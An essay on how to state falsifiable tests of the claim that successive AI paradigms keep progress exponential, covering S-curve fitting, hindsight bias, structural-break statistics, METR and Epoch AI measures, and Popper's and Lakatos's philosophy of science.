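# Falsification criteria for the claim that new AI paradigms will sustain exponential progress

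## What the stacked S-curve claim says

The stacked S-curve claim is that every method of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems eventually levels off, but new methods will take over in time to keep overall progress exponential. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, popularised a general version as the law of accelerating returns. The idea is now a common reply to predictions that AI is about to hit a limit.

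A good deal of money depends on whether the claim is true. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the AI boom as a series of bets, now backed by trillions of dollars, on exponential growth in the technology, demand for it, and the supply of chips, power and data. In its usual form the claim is hard to test, because a defender can describe any slowdown as the pause before the next method arrives. Falsification criteria are meant to prevent this. They are observations that would count against the claim under a rule written down beforehand.

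### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The speed of growth is usually given as a doubling time, T. A quantity that starts at y₀ reaches y₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles about 1.7 times a year, which multiplies it by roughly 3.3. Exponential growth curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary graph. It is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100), and the slope of the line gives the number of doublings a year.

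No real process keeps this up for ever. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses the example of an epidemic: total cases multiply while nearly everyone is still open to infection, then slow as the disease runs out of people. The result is an S-curve, or sigmoid. Its best-known form is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

Here L is the ceiling, a sets the curve's position in time, and b sets its steepness. The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve is b(1 − y/L). While y is tiny next to L, that rate is almost exactly the constant b, so growth is nearly exponential. The curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, where the proportional rate has fallen to half of b. Forecasters used S-curves more than any other growth curve in the work that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed.

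A small example shows how little the early data reveal. All three quantities below start at 1 and, to begin with, double every year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
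| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

At year 5 the values are within about 3% of each other, so modest measurement error would hide the difference. Someone with five years of data could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000 or 10,000, or whether there was one at all. By year 14 the values differ by a factor of 17.

Two competent groups already disagree about whether AI progress is exponential, using much the same data, as the table would lead one to expect. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, fits an exponential to its capability data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has seen no sign of slowing, and that fitting a logistic to only the left side of the curve can give wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* reports a sigmoid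 fit to METR's data in which the inflection point has already passed.

### How several S-curves add up to a line

Here, a paradigm is a family of methods with its own performance ceiling. One candidate is scaled pre-training, in which developers train ever larger models on ever more data. Another is trained reasoning, in which models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. A paradigm's successor is a new paradigm that raises performance again after the earlier one's gains have flattened.

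Suppose each paradigm in a long series has a ceiling 32 times as high as the previous one's, reaches its inflection point five years after it, and doubles every six months while young. Starting at one inflection point, the sum of all the paradigms grows by factors of 1.70, 1.54, 2.00, 2.59 and 2.35 over the next five years. The next paradigm then reaches its inflection point and the cycle repeats. The total therefore grows 32-fold every five years, or one doubling a year on average. It never strays more than about 26% from a steady exponential, so on a logarithmic plot covering several powers of ten it looks almost like a straight line.

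The slope of that line equals the number of doublings from one ceiling to the next divided by the years between paradigms, which in this case is five doublings over five years. This long-run rate doesn't depend on how fast each paradigm grows early on. A burst of fast progress just after a new method appears is poor evidence of how much higher the new ceiling is or how soon new paradigms arrive.

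The history of technology offers some support for stacking. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites studies in which performance improves exponentially over the long term, while S-curves describe only short segments. This finding applies to record performance across a whole field of technology, such as computer chips under Moore's law, rather than to single products or components. The stacked claim is also about a whole field, so the comparison is appropriate, but a field can run out of successor technologies. Alexander himself gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next generation.

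### The claim in its holders' terms

Alexander set out the case for AI in two essays in May 2026. The first, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, replies to the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". He accepts the slogan as technically true, but objects that people use it as if it showed when the curve will bend. They usually place the bend at about the time they are writing.

Alexander gives three main examples. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Year after year, official energy forecasters expected solar installation to level out, but it kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data and forecast a slowdown, which Alexander thinks the next model release refuted. These are good examples, but he chose them because they were notable mistakes,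 so they cannot show how often such predictions fail. For instance, demographers correctly expected world population growth to slow, and the growth rate peaked in the 1960s.

Alexander says a forecaster's best alternative is to understand the process well enough to calculate its limit, as an engineer might for a ramjet. If that isn't possible, he recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which gives it roughly seven more years. He says anyone who expects it to stop earlier should offer either a model of the process or a reason to reject the rule.

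All this would apply to any trend. The part about paradigms comes in Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which he addresses to people who think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind. Those people conclude that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. Alexander thinks the conclusion fails even if the premise is true. He lists the landmarks on the road to current models:

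- 1950s: neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of such cells
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer, the network design on which LLMs rest
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned LLMs into usable chatbots
- 2024: chain of thought and test-time compute, which let a model spend more computation on a problem before it answers

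He uses the ages of the larger advances to estimate roughly how long the next one will take, and gets years rather than generations. But the entries on his list are unevenly spaced, with more than four decades between the perceptron and deep learning and only two years between the last two entries. They also differ in size. A new network design might well have a ceiling of its own, but it is much less clear that RLHF does. Successors have arrived quickly of late if every entry counts, as a defender of the claim might argue, but a sceptic might count only deep learning and the transformer.

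Alexander writes that new paradigms have let scaling continue after older ones stopped turning extra scale into results efficiently. LLMs still do this efficiently, so the leading laboratories don't need a replacement and have little reason to risk one. If scaling LLMs stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try proposals they already have, after which scaling resumes. He thinks the new paradigm will most likely start at the level where LLMs stopped and improve at the same rate, so he would forecast AI by extrapolating from current LLMs even if LLMs themselves fall short.

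This is more specific than predicting that some new paradigm will appear, because it gives a starting level, a rate and a rough waiting time. But Alexander presents each as likely rather than committing himself to it. His account of the laboratories' incentives also means that the lack of a visible successor today would not be evidence against him, since he thinks nobody would be pushing hard for one yet. Other defenders add that careful people tend to overrate obstacles, because obstacles are concrete and easy to list, while the methods that will get round them do not exist yet.

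The general claim sets no limit on how long the flat stretches last, so it is compatible with a pause of three months or of thirty years. In the numerical example above, suppose the next paradigm reaches its inflection point in year 10 instead of year 5, and the later ones are delayed by the same amount. The total then grows by about 9% between years 2 and 5, whereas the straight line implies an eightfold rise. The successor still arrives and the curves still stack, but forecasts based on the line are badly wrong for years. AI has had slow periods before, the "AI winters" of roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000, but it is disputed whether they broke any measured trend, and the playing strength of chess programs shows no obvious slowdown. Alexander's figure of a few months would answer this objection if he could show that it was right, but his only support for it is the argument that laboratories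 keep spare ideas in reserve.

### Two measures, and what a test must fix

Two measures of AI progress cover enough years to be useful here. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To estimate time horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, which it has since enlarged from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026).

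The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. A single benchmark is poorly suited to tracking a long trend because, by Epoch AI's estimate, models tend to reach the top of it within one to three years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimated capability rises linearly over time, so steady progress on the ECI means a constant number of points a year.

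Both measures cover the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, the closest thing to a recent paradigm change with decent data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest (for the time horizon, after taking logarithms). Reasoning models brought a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, whereas Alexander expects an equal rate. But the older kind of model was still improving when reasoning models overtook it. Epoch AI estimates its rate at 6 ECI points a year, against 14 for the reasoning frontier. We can therefore learn little from this case about how long the wait for a new method would be after an old one had stalled.

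It also shows how much room there is to argue afterwards about what happened. To remove that room, a defender of the stacked S-curve claim would have to publish an advance statement, a dated public record of the claim and of the verdict that each outcome will bring. It must fix three things:

- **The measure.** One quantity on which the claim will stand or fall, with its version and the rules for revising it.
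- **The rate.** The slope that progress must keep up on a logarithmic plot, as a doubling time or as doublings a year.
- **The gap.** The longest time allowed between the flattening of one paradigm and the point where its successor restores the required rate. Flattening itself needs a definition too: a fall in the rate below a stated threshold, for a stated period.

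## Why curves joined after the event are weak evidence

Much of the support for the stacked S-curve claim comes from charts of past progress, the best known of which is Kurzweil's chart of computing hardware. These charts join a series of S-curves so that together they follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The person drawing the chart chooses which curves to join, and where, after the data are in. A chart made this way can be accurate in every detail and still be poor evidence that the next paradigm will arrive on time, because the person who drew it knew which methods had succeeded and could adjust the curves until they fitted.

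### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to predict than it really was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One of the events was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to groups. A "before" group read only the account. Four "after" groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but each group was given a different one, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome in light of the account.

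Among English-speaking students, the before group gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The before group gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than the before group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

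The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

Fischhoff acknowledges that some of this may be reasonable, since the result of a war is evidence about which side was stronger. The results of the other two experiments are harder to justify. In one, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it, but they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than the before group had. In the other, students tried to guess the answers of people who had not seen an ending, and having read one themselves raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

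FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. I would therefore not rely on the exact size of the effect.

A historian of technology is in much the same position as the after groups. Anyone looking back on AI from 2026 knows that large neural networks succeeded, so the work that led to them seems important and the rival work seems a distraction. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians give "an appearance of inevitability" to the existing order in this way. In the mid-1980s, many people would have named expert systems, programs built from rules that human specialists supplied, as the coming paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks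 omits them because it includes only work that led to current models. Such a list will always show that a successor arrived. To learn how often successors arrive on time, one would have to go back to each date, list the methods that looked promising then, and count the failures too.

Memory is also unreliable. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone who sincerely remembers expecting reasoning models may be making the same mistake, which is one reason to ask for a dated record.

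### The free choices in stitching

Even an analyst with no hindsight bias would have a great deal of freedom. At least four things are open:

- what counts as a paradigm (RLHF could be one, or it could be a refinement of pre-training)
- where each curve starts and ends (a method might start with the first paper, the first working model or the first product)
- which measure goes on the vertical axis
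- which models to include (all of them, only those that set a record, or only the main releases of a few companies)

These choices multiply quickly. Suppose an analyst wants to divide 15 models, in order of release, among three paradigms with at least three models each. There are 28 ways to do this. With four measures and four ways of selecting the models, there are 448 possible charts, even if everyone agrees that there were three paradigms. Looking at the data first and then drawing the version that seems most natural has much the same effect as trying them all and choosing the most favorable.

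The curves are also flexible. Each logistic curve has three parameters, so three curves have at least nine, or eleven if the analyst also picks the two dates where they join. A straight line on a logarithmic plot has two. A typical data set has only about fifteen frontier models.

A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost exponential, so an analyst can always make three of them fit about as well as a single exponential, whether or not there were any paradigms. The extra parameters then fit the noise. For ordinary linear models, the squared error left after fitting is, on average, proportional to the number of data points minus the number of parameters. If fifteen AI models were scattered randomly around a straight line, the expected error would be proportional to 13 for the line and 6 for a nine-parameter model, a fall of more than half even though the extra parameters described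 no real pattern. The rule is only approximate for logistic curves, but it gives a rough idea of how weak a close fit is as evidence here.

### Breaks at dates picked from the data

Statisticians have studied a simpler form of this problem, with straight lines instead of S-curves. A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. To test for one, an analyst fits a single trend to all the data, fits it again with a change allowed at the chosen date, and calculates a statistic that grows with the improvement in fit. If the statistic exceeds a critical value, the analyst concludes there was a break. In a 5% test, random scatter alone would push the statistic above the critical value one time in twenty.

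Testing for a break at a given date works if the date came from somewhere other than the data. An analyst who tries every date and reports the best one is more likely to get a large statistic by chance, and so needs a higher critical value. Donald Andrews published a table of such values in 1993. The figures below come from the more accurate version in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

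| What may change at the break | Critical value (5%), date fixed at mid-sample | Critical value (5%), date picked from the middle 70% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One parameter | 3.79 | 8.68 |
| Two parameters, such as level and slope | 5.97 | 11.72 |

With one parameter, the statistic is the square of the ratio of the estimated change to its standard error. An analyst who chose the date beforehand therefore needs a change of about 1.9 standard errors, while one who searched for the date needs about 2.9.

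Even the higher values are probably too low for AI trends. They assume explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour is stable over time, and the calendar date does not meet that assumption. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, also warns that tests of this kind find breaks far too often in small samples. Hansen's example is US GDP from 1960 to 2011, a series of about 200 quarterly observations. Andrews' table gives a 0.8% chance of so large a statistic without a break, but a simulation fitted to the data gives 10.6%. Hansen adds that the tests have little power to detect a break near the end of the data, which is where people most want to know whether AI progress has changed.

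A real example is the decades-long argument among economists over whether economic shocks have permanent effects. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser examined 14 US economic series and concluded that shocks to 13 of them were permanent, meaning that after a slump the series does not return to its old trend line. This property is called a unit root. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, reconsidered the question but allowed the trend to break once, at the crash of 1929 or, for a separate postwar series, at the oil shock of 1973. By the count in Byrne and Perman (2006), *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, Perron found 10 of 13 series to be stable around a broken trend.

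Perron chose his break dates knowing how the series had behaved, although the dates were unsurprising, especially 1929. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews (1990) objected to treating the dates as independent of the data. They estimated the date of each break and adjusted the critical values accordingly. By Byrne and Perman's count, only 3 of the 13 series now passed: industrial production, nominal GNP and real GNP. The evidence for those three was stronger than Perron had found, so the correction does not always weaken a case. When two other economists allowed two breaks at estimated dates, 5 series passed.

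*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) measured more directly how searching for a break affects the test. Christiano simulated postwar US GNP thousands of times with no break in the trend, picked the best-looking break in each series, and applied the standard 5% test. The test found a break in 98% to 100% of the series. Part of the error came from the limited length of the series, but after Christiano corrected for that, the test still found breaks in 65% to 72%. Allowing for the search as well raised the critical value from 3.1 in the standard table to 10.2 in one of the two models. The significance level of the most convincing break in the real data, at the start of 1950, rose from 0.5% to over 40%.

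The 1973 break is closer to the AI case, because there was an obvious event to explain it. Christiano put its significance level at 40–60% if economists had considered only dates from 1973 to 1978, and at 60–75% if they had considered the whole decade. Readers can't easily tell which range applies, because a researcher who looked at only a few dates may have got the idea from a colleague who had looked at all of them. The same problem applies to anyone who dates a new AI paradigm to late 2024 or says that progress flattened in a particular month.

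Estimating the break date doesn't fully solve the problem. *Is There a Trend Break in US GNP?* reports simulations in which Zivot and Andrews' test often misclassified the temporary effects of wars and depressions as lasting changes in trend. A few delayed releases could similarly look like a flattening on a chart of AI progress.

### Ceilings fitted before the bend

People who predict a plateau also rely on fitted curves, and theirs may be even less reliable. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data are enough to estimate a logistic curve's growth rate but not its ceiling or inflection point. This is why the curves in the earlier table were so hard to tell apart at year 5.

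For some S-curves the ceiling is impossible to find early even with perfect data. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a quantity with ceiling L whose growth follows

y′(t) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L) · y

A growth curve can be exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then start to slow. Two such curves with ceilings of 10 and 1,000 can be identical until they reach 5, so no number of measurements below that level could separate them. Something similar can happen when a new technology spreads, because the early data come entirely from enthusiasts, who may behave differently from the people who would have to adopt it later for growth to continue.

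If a forecaster fits a logistic curve anyway, the fit tends to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. In a simulated epidemic, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, and fitted ceilings tended towards twice the current level. This may partly explain Alexander's complaint that people place the bend at about the time they are writing. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, at least when the slowdown does not begin very early.

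Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly announced that world oil production was about to peak, but it kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper forecast that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times that.

One of their simulations looks more encouraging than it should, because its starting assumption was centred on the right answer. They took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 if they already knew the growth rate. Before seeing any data, they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the true value.

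Independent knowledge of the ceiling would help. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a benchmark score cannot go above 100%. METR's time horizon has no such obvious limit, so the ceiling in a sigmoid fit like the Wharton team's has no outside check.

The claim that stacked S-curves sustain exponential progress has the same weakness, because a chart of them needs a ceiling for every paradigm. Developers often move on from a method while it is still improving, as they did when reasoning models overtook older models. Nobody then observes where the old method would have levelled off, so whoever draws the chart has to assume a ceiling for it.

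### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

There are better ways to look for a change of paradigm in past data. The most careful attempt so far is probably the April 2026 study in which Epoch AI asked whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. For each measure it compared eight candidate curves, where y is ability and t is time in years:

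| Candidate | Form | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break, at a date picked from the data | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
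| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI scored the curves on how well they forecast data they had not been fitted to. It used expanding-window validation, fitting each curve to the models released up to an early cutoff, measuring the errors on later models, then adding one more observation to the fitting data and repeating the process. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024. Epoch AI recorded errors over several periods but chose beforehand to judge the curves mainly on the six months after each cutoff.

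The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. All three show the jump and faster trend described earlier for reasoning models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not concentrated on coding under restrictions as tight as WeirdML's. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real break. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have worked hard to improve their models. The speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

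This design deals with several of the problems above. A curve with spare parameters that fit the noise will usually forecast badly, so flexibility alone is not an advantage. Because Epoch AI had already chosen the six-month window, it could not switch to whichever one gave the most striking result. It also selected and arranged the data in four different ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. It then checked whether leaving out single observations or short stretches of data would change which curve ranked first, though it describes this check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

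The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models still relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI made it after reasoning models had appeared and done well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, three months after the first cutoff for the ECI. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a second line among the candidates, and could not have estimated its slope without at least two reasoning models.

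The boundary is also somewhat arbitrary. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began to use more computation when models answer, to rely more on reinforcement learning after pre-training, and to have models write out their reasoning. An analyst could have split the data by any of these changes. The piecewise line more fairly represents what a forecaster could have done at the time, because it doesn't require labeling the new kind of model. However, it did less well overall.

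The list of candidate curves also limits the result. Apart from the two made of separate line segments, every curve on it has a constant or rising pace. That is sensible in a study of acceleration, but it means the study did not test a logistic curve or a stack of them. The study is good evidence of one past speed-up at about the time a new method arrived. To test the next such change as strictly, someone would have to write down, before the first model of the new kind appears, how to recognise one, and then judge the forecast only on models released afterwards.

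## Wording the claim so that it can fail

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people can test a hypothesis only after someone has put it forward. Proposing it early is not enough, though, if no later event could count against it. "There will be a new AI paradigm after this one" has this problem because it sets no deadline, so if no successor has appeared by 2030, one may still appear later.

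Popper called such sentences strictly existential statements. They assert that something exists, with no limit on where or when. Finding one white raven would prove "there are white ravens", but no observation could refute it, because nobody can search all of space and time. One white raven would also refute "all ravens are black", which no number of black ravens could prove. Popper wanted science to consist of statements that observation can refute, so he counted existential statements on their own as metaphysics.

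The claim "A successor will appear by the end of 2030" has a deadline, so people can check in January 2031 whether it came true, but they still need to know what to look for. Popper illustrates this with hafnium, element 72. Chemists had reason to think it existed, but by his account they searched in vain until the physicist Niels Bohr worked out several of its properties from his theory of the atom.

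Defenders of the stacked S-curve claim can rarely describe the next paradigm in that way, and Popper thought nobody could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. Even if he was right, someone can still predict METR's time horizon for 2030 without knowing which method will produce it, just as a demographer can forecast births without knowing who the parents will be.

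### Trends and laws

Popper also distinguished trends from laws. A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may end when the conditions behind it change. He gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law, decades before Kurzweil wrote of a "law of accelerating returns". Popper accepted that trends are real and useful to know about, but he objected to basing predictions on a trend that needs explaining.

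The claim should include the conditions it depends on. Otherwise, after a slowdown, a defender can point to an unstated condition that wasn't met. A defender might predict, for example, that the time horizon will keep growing at the required rate if spending on computing power grows by at least 50% a year. Like the measure, the condition needs a number and a date.

Experienced forecasters still leave some room for interpretation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI would probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers, provided there was no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Two people could easily disagree about whether a two-week pause in training was substantial.

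### Four versions of the claim

People who defend the stacked S-curve claim may mean any of four things, from weakest to strongest:

| Version | Wording | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eventual | A successor will come some day. | Nothing |
| Dated | Once the current paradigm flattens, a successor will raise the tracked measure again within a stated time. | Flattening, and then no successor within that time |
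| Restored rate | The successor will also bring the measure back to the required rate within a stated gap. | Flattening, and then a rate still too low at the end of the gap |
| Sustained rate | The measure will keep to the required rate, whatever the cause. | A rate below the required one over a stated period |

Suppose a measure has been doubling twice a year and then stalls. A new method appears after 18 months, and the measure then doubles once a year. If the advance statement allowed two years, the dated version holds but the restored-rate version fails.

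If the new method restores the full two doublings a year, the restored-rate version survives, but the measure stays 18 months behind its old line. It has lost three doublings, so it is at one-eighth of the level the line implied. Whether the sustained-rate version survives depends on the period chosen. It fails over the 18 months of the stall. Over a decade that includes the stall, the measure doubles 17 times instead of 20, and a lenient judge might accept that.

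Alexander's forecast of a few months of confusion is closest to the restored-rate version of the claim. But in the same essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he uses Lindy's Law to estimate a wait of about nine years for another advance as big as the transformer. A judge would have to know whether he counts any unused idea that restarts scaling as a paradigm, which would fit the shorter wait, or only an advance as big as the transformer, which would fit the longer one.

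The dated and restored-rate versions can be tested only after a paradigm has flattened. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so neither can be tested on its measure yet. The sustained-rate version can be tested now, but success would be weak evidence for stacking. The measure might keep its rate because a single paradigm never flattened, and anyone who extended the straight line would have made the same prediction. A defender would do best to commit to the sustained rate as the main test and the restored rate as a second test if flattening occurs.

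The wording should also specify whether faster progress than predicted counts against the claim. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back at figures he had published in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026, and they turned out to be too low. Such a result easily satisfies a claim that sets a minimum rate of progress, but counts against a claim that the rate will stay constant.

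People who expect a plateau also need to make their claim testable. "AI progress will level off eventually" is as unfalsifiable as "a successor will come eventually". They would have to say by what date the rate of progress will have fallen, by how much, and how long it will stay down. A fitted S-curve is a poor source for that date, for the reasons Sandberg and colleagues gave.

### Rescuing a failed prediction

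To get a prediction from the idea of stacked S-curves, one must also choose a measure, define a paradigm and set a deadline. If the prediction fails, a defender can keep the idea and change one of these choices.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who revised Popper's theory, thought that scientists do this all the time and are often right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that, in his terms, a research programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. When a planet strays from its calculated orbit, for example, a follower of Newton looks for another body pulling on it and keeps the law of gravitation unchanged.

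It can be hard to tell a good adjustment from an excuse. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, called a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts something new and unexpected and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise the series is degenerating. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters, he argued, explained each failed prediction with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

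His rule works well for AI forecasts. Suppose METR's time horizon stops rising and a defender switches to the ECI, which is still rising. Measures of AI differ so much that a switch can easily reverse the verdict. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's time horizon with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. Switching measures just because the first one no longer supports the claim is ad hoc. But the defender might argue that METR had run out of long tasks, and predict that the same models would return to the old trend line once METR added some. METR could test that prediction, so the change would be legitimate.

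If the deadline is close and no successor is in sight, a defender may also be tempted to stretch the definition of a paradigm to include a modest refinement in training. Lakatos called this sort of move a content-decreasing reinterpretation, because it changes the words without implying anything new. The broader definition would be more defensible if the defender also predicted that scaling up the refinement would keep producing gains long after the old method had stopped doing so.

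A defender who responds to a missed deadline by adding two years makes no new prediction. Blaming a shortage of chips is better, provided the defender also predicts that laboratories with plenty of chips will turn out to have kept to the old rate of progress.

Changing a forecast's date does not always protect it from being proved wrong. Before their November forecast, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace human researchers would arrive before 2029. They moved the date to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They announced the change, gave their reason, and chose an earlier date, so they could be proved wrong sooner.

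Even a legitimate change to a definition does not undo the original failure. Popper's rule was that anyone who alters a definition has made a new theory and must test it from the beginning. The old advance statement should therefore stay on record as failed, next to the new one. One failure refutes only that statement, but after several, each explained away, it would be reasonable to give up the general claim too.

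But judges can be wrong about what is ad hoc. Popper's own example of an ad hoc hypothesis was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects contract as they move, which he thought had no testable consequences but later admitted did.

### Extrapolation as a rule of thumb

Some defenders retreat to a weaker position when critics press them. In one online exchange, a critic asked why each new development should arrive just in time to keep the curve exponential, rather than leaving a flat stretch between S-curves. The defender replied that growth need not be exactly exponential, and that the forecast that a curve will continue deserves some weight as a correction for people's habit of overrating obstacles. The defender added that anyone who lists the causes of a trend is likely to miss some, such as the incentives that keep drawing in new people and ideas, and thought this explained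 why extrapolators had so often been right even when they were wrong about what drove the trend.

Another participant asked which class of trends this was true of, and how true it was. An extrapolation of Spain's GDP in 2009, for instance, might have been badly wrong about the next ten years. Nearly everyone would give extrapolation "some weight", but people disagree about how much it deserves compared with reasoning about causes.

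No single trend can settle a claim that is only a rule of thumb. If AI progress stopped next year, a defender could fairly reply that the rule doesn't have to work every time. An early end would hardly refute Lindy's Law either, since Alexander calculates in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that it gives a 22% chance that the AI trend will end within two years.

Lindy's Law should be tested against many trends. It implies that about half of the trends observed on arbitrary dates will last at least as long again as they already have. Suppose a researcher took 40 trends from old reports, without looking at what happened next, and found that only 12 had lasted that long. If the rule were correct and the trends were independent, the chance of 12 or fewer would be under 1%, so the result would be strong evidence against the rule.

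Choosing the 40 trends fairly would be the hard part, because trends that stopped are easy to forget. Many forecasts about one subject are also weaker evidence than they seem. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower AI progress than the previous 18 months had brought. Because those forecasts were all about AI, they amount to little more than one case in a test of extrapolation in general.

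### The burden of proof

Alexander puts the burden of proof on doubters by demanding that they offer either a model or a reason to reject Lindy's Law. He expects a model to cover data centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and doubters to say where it differs from other forecasters' models.

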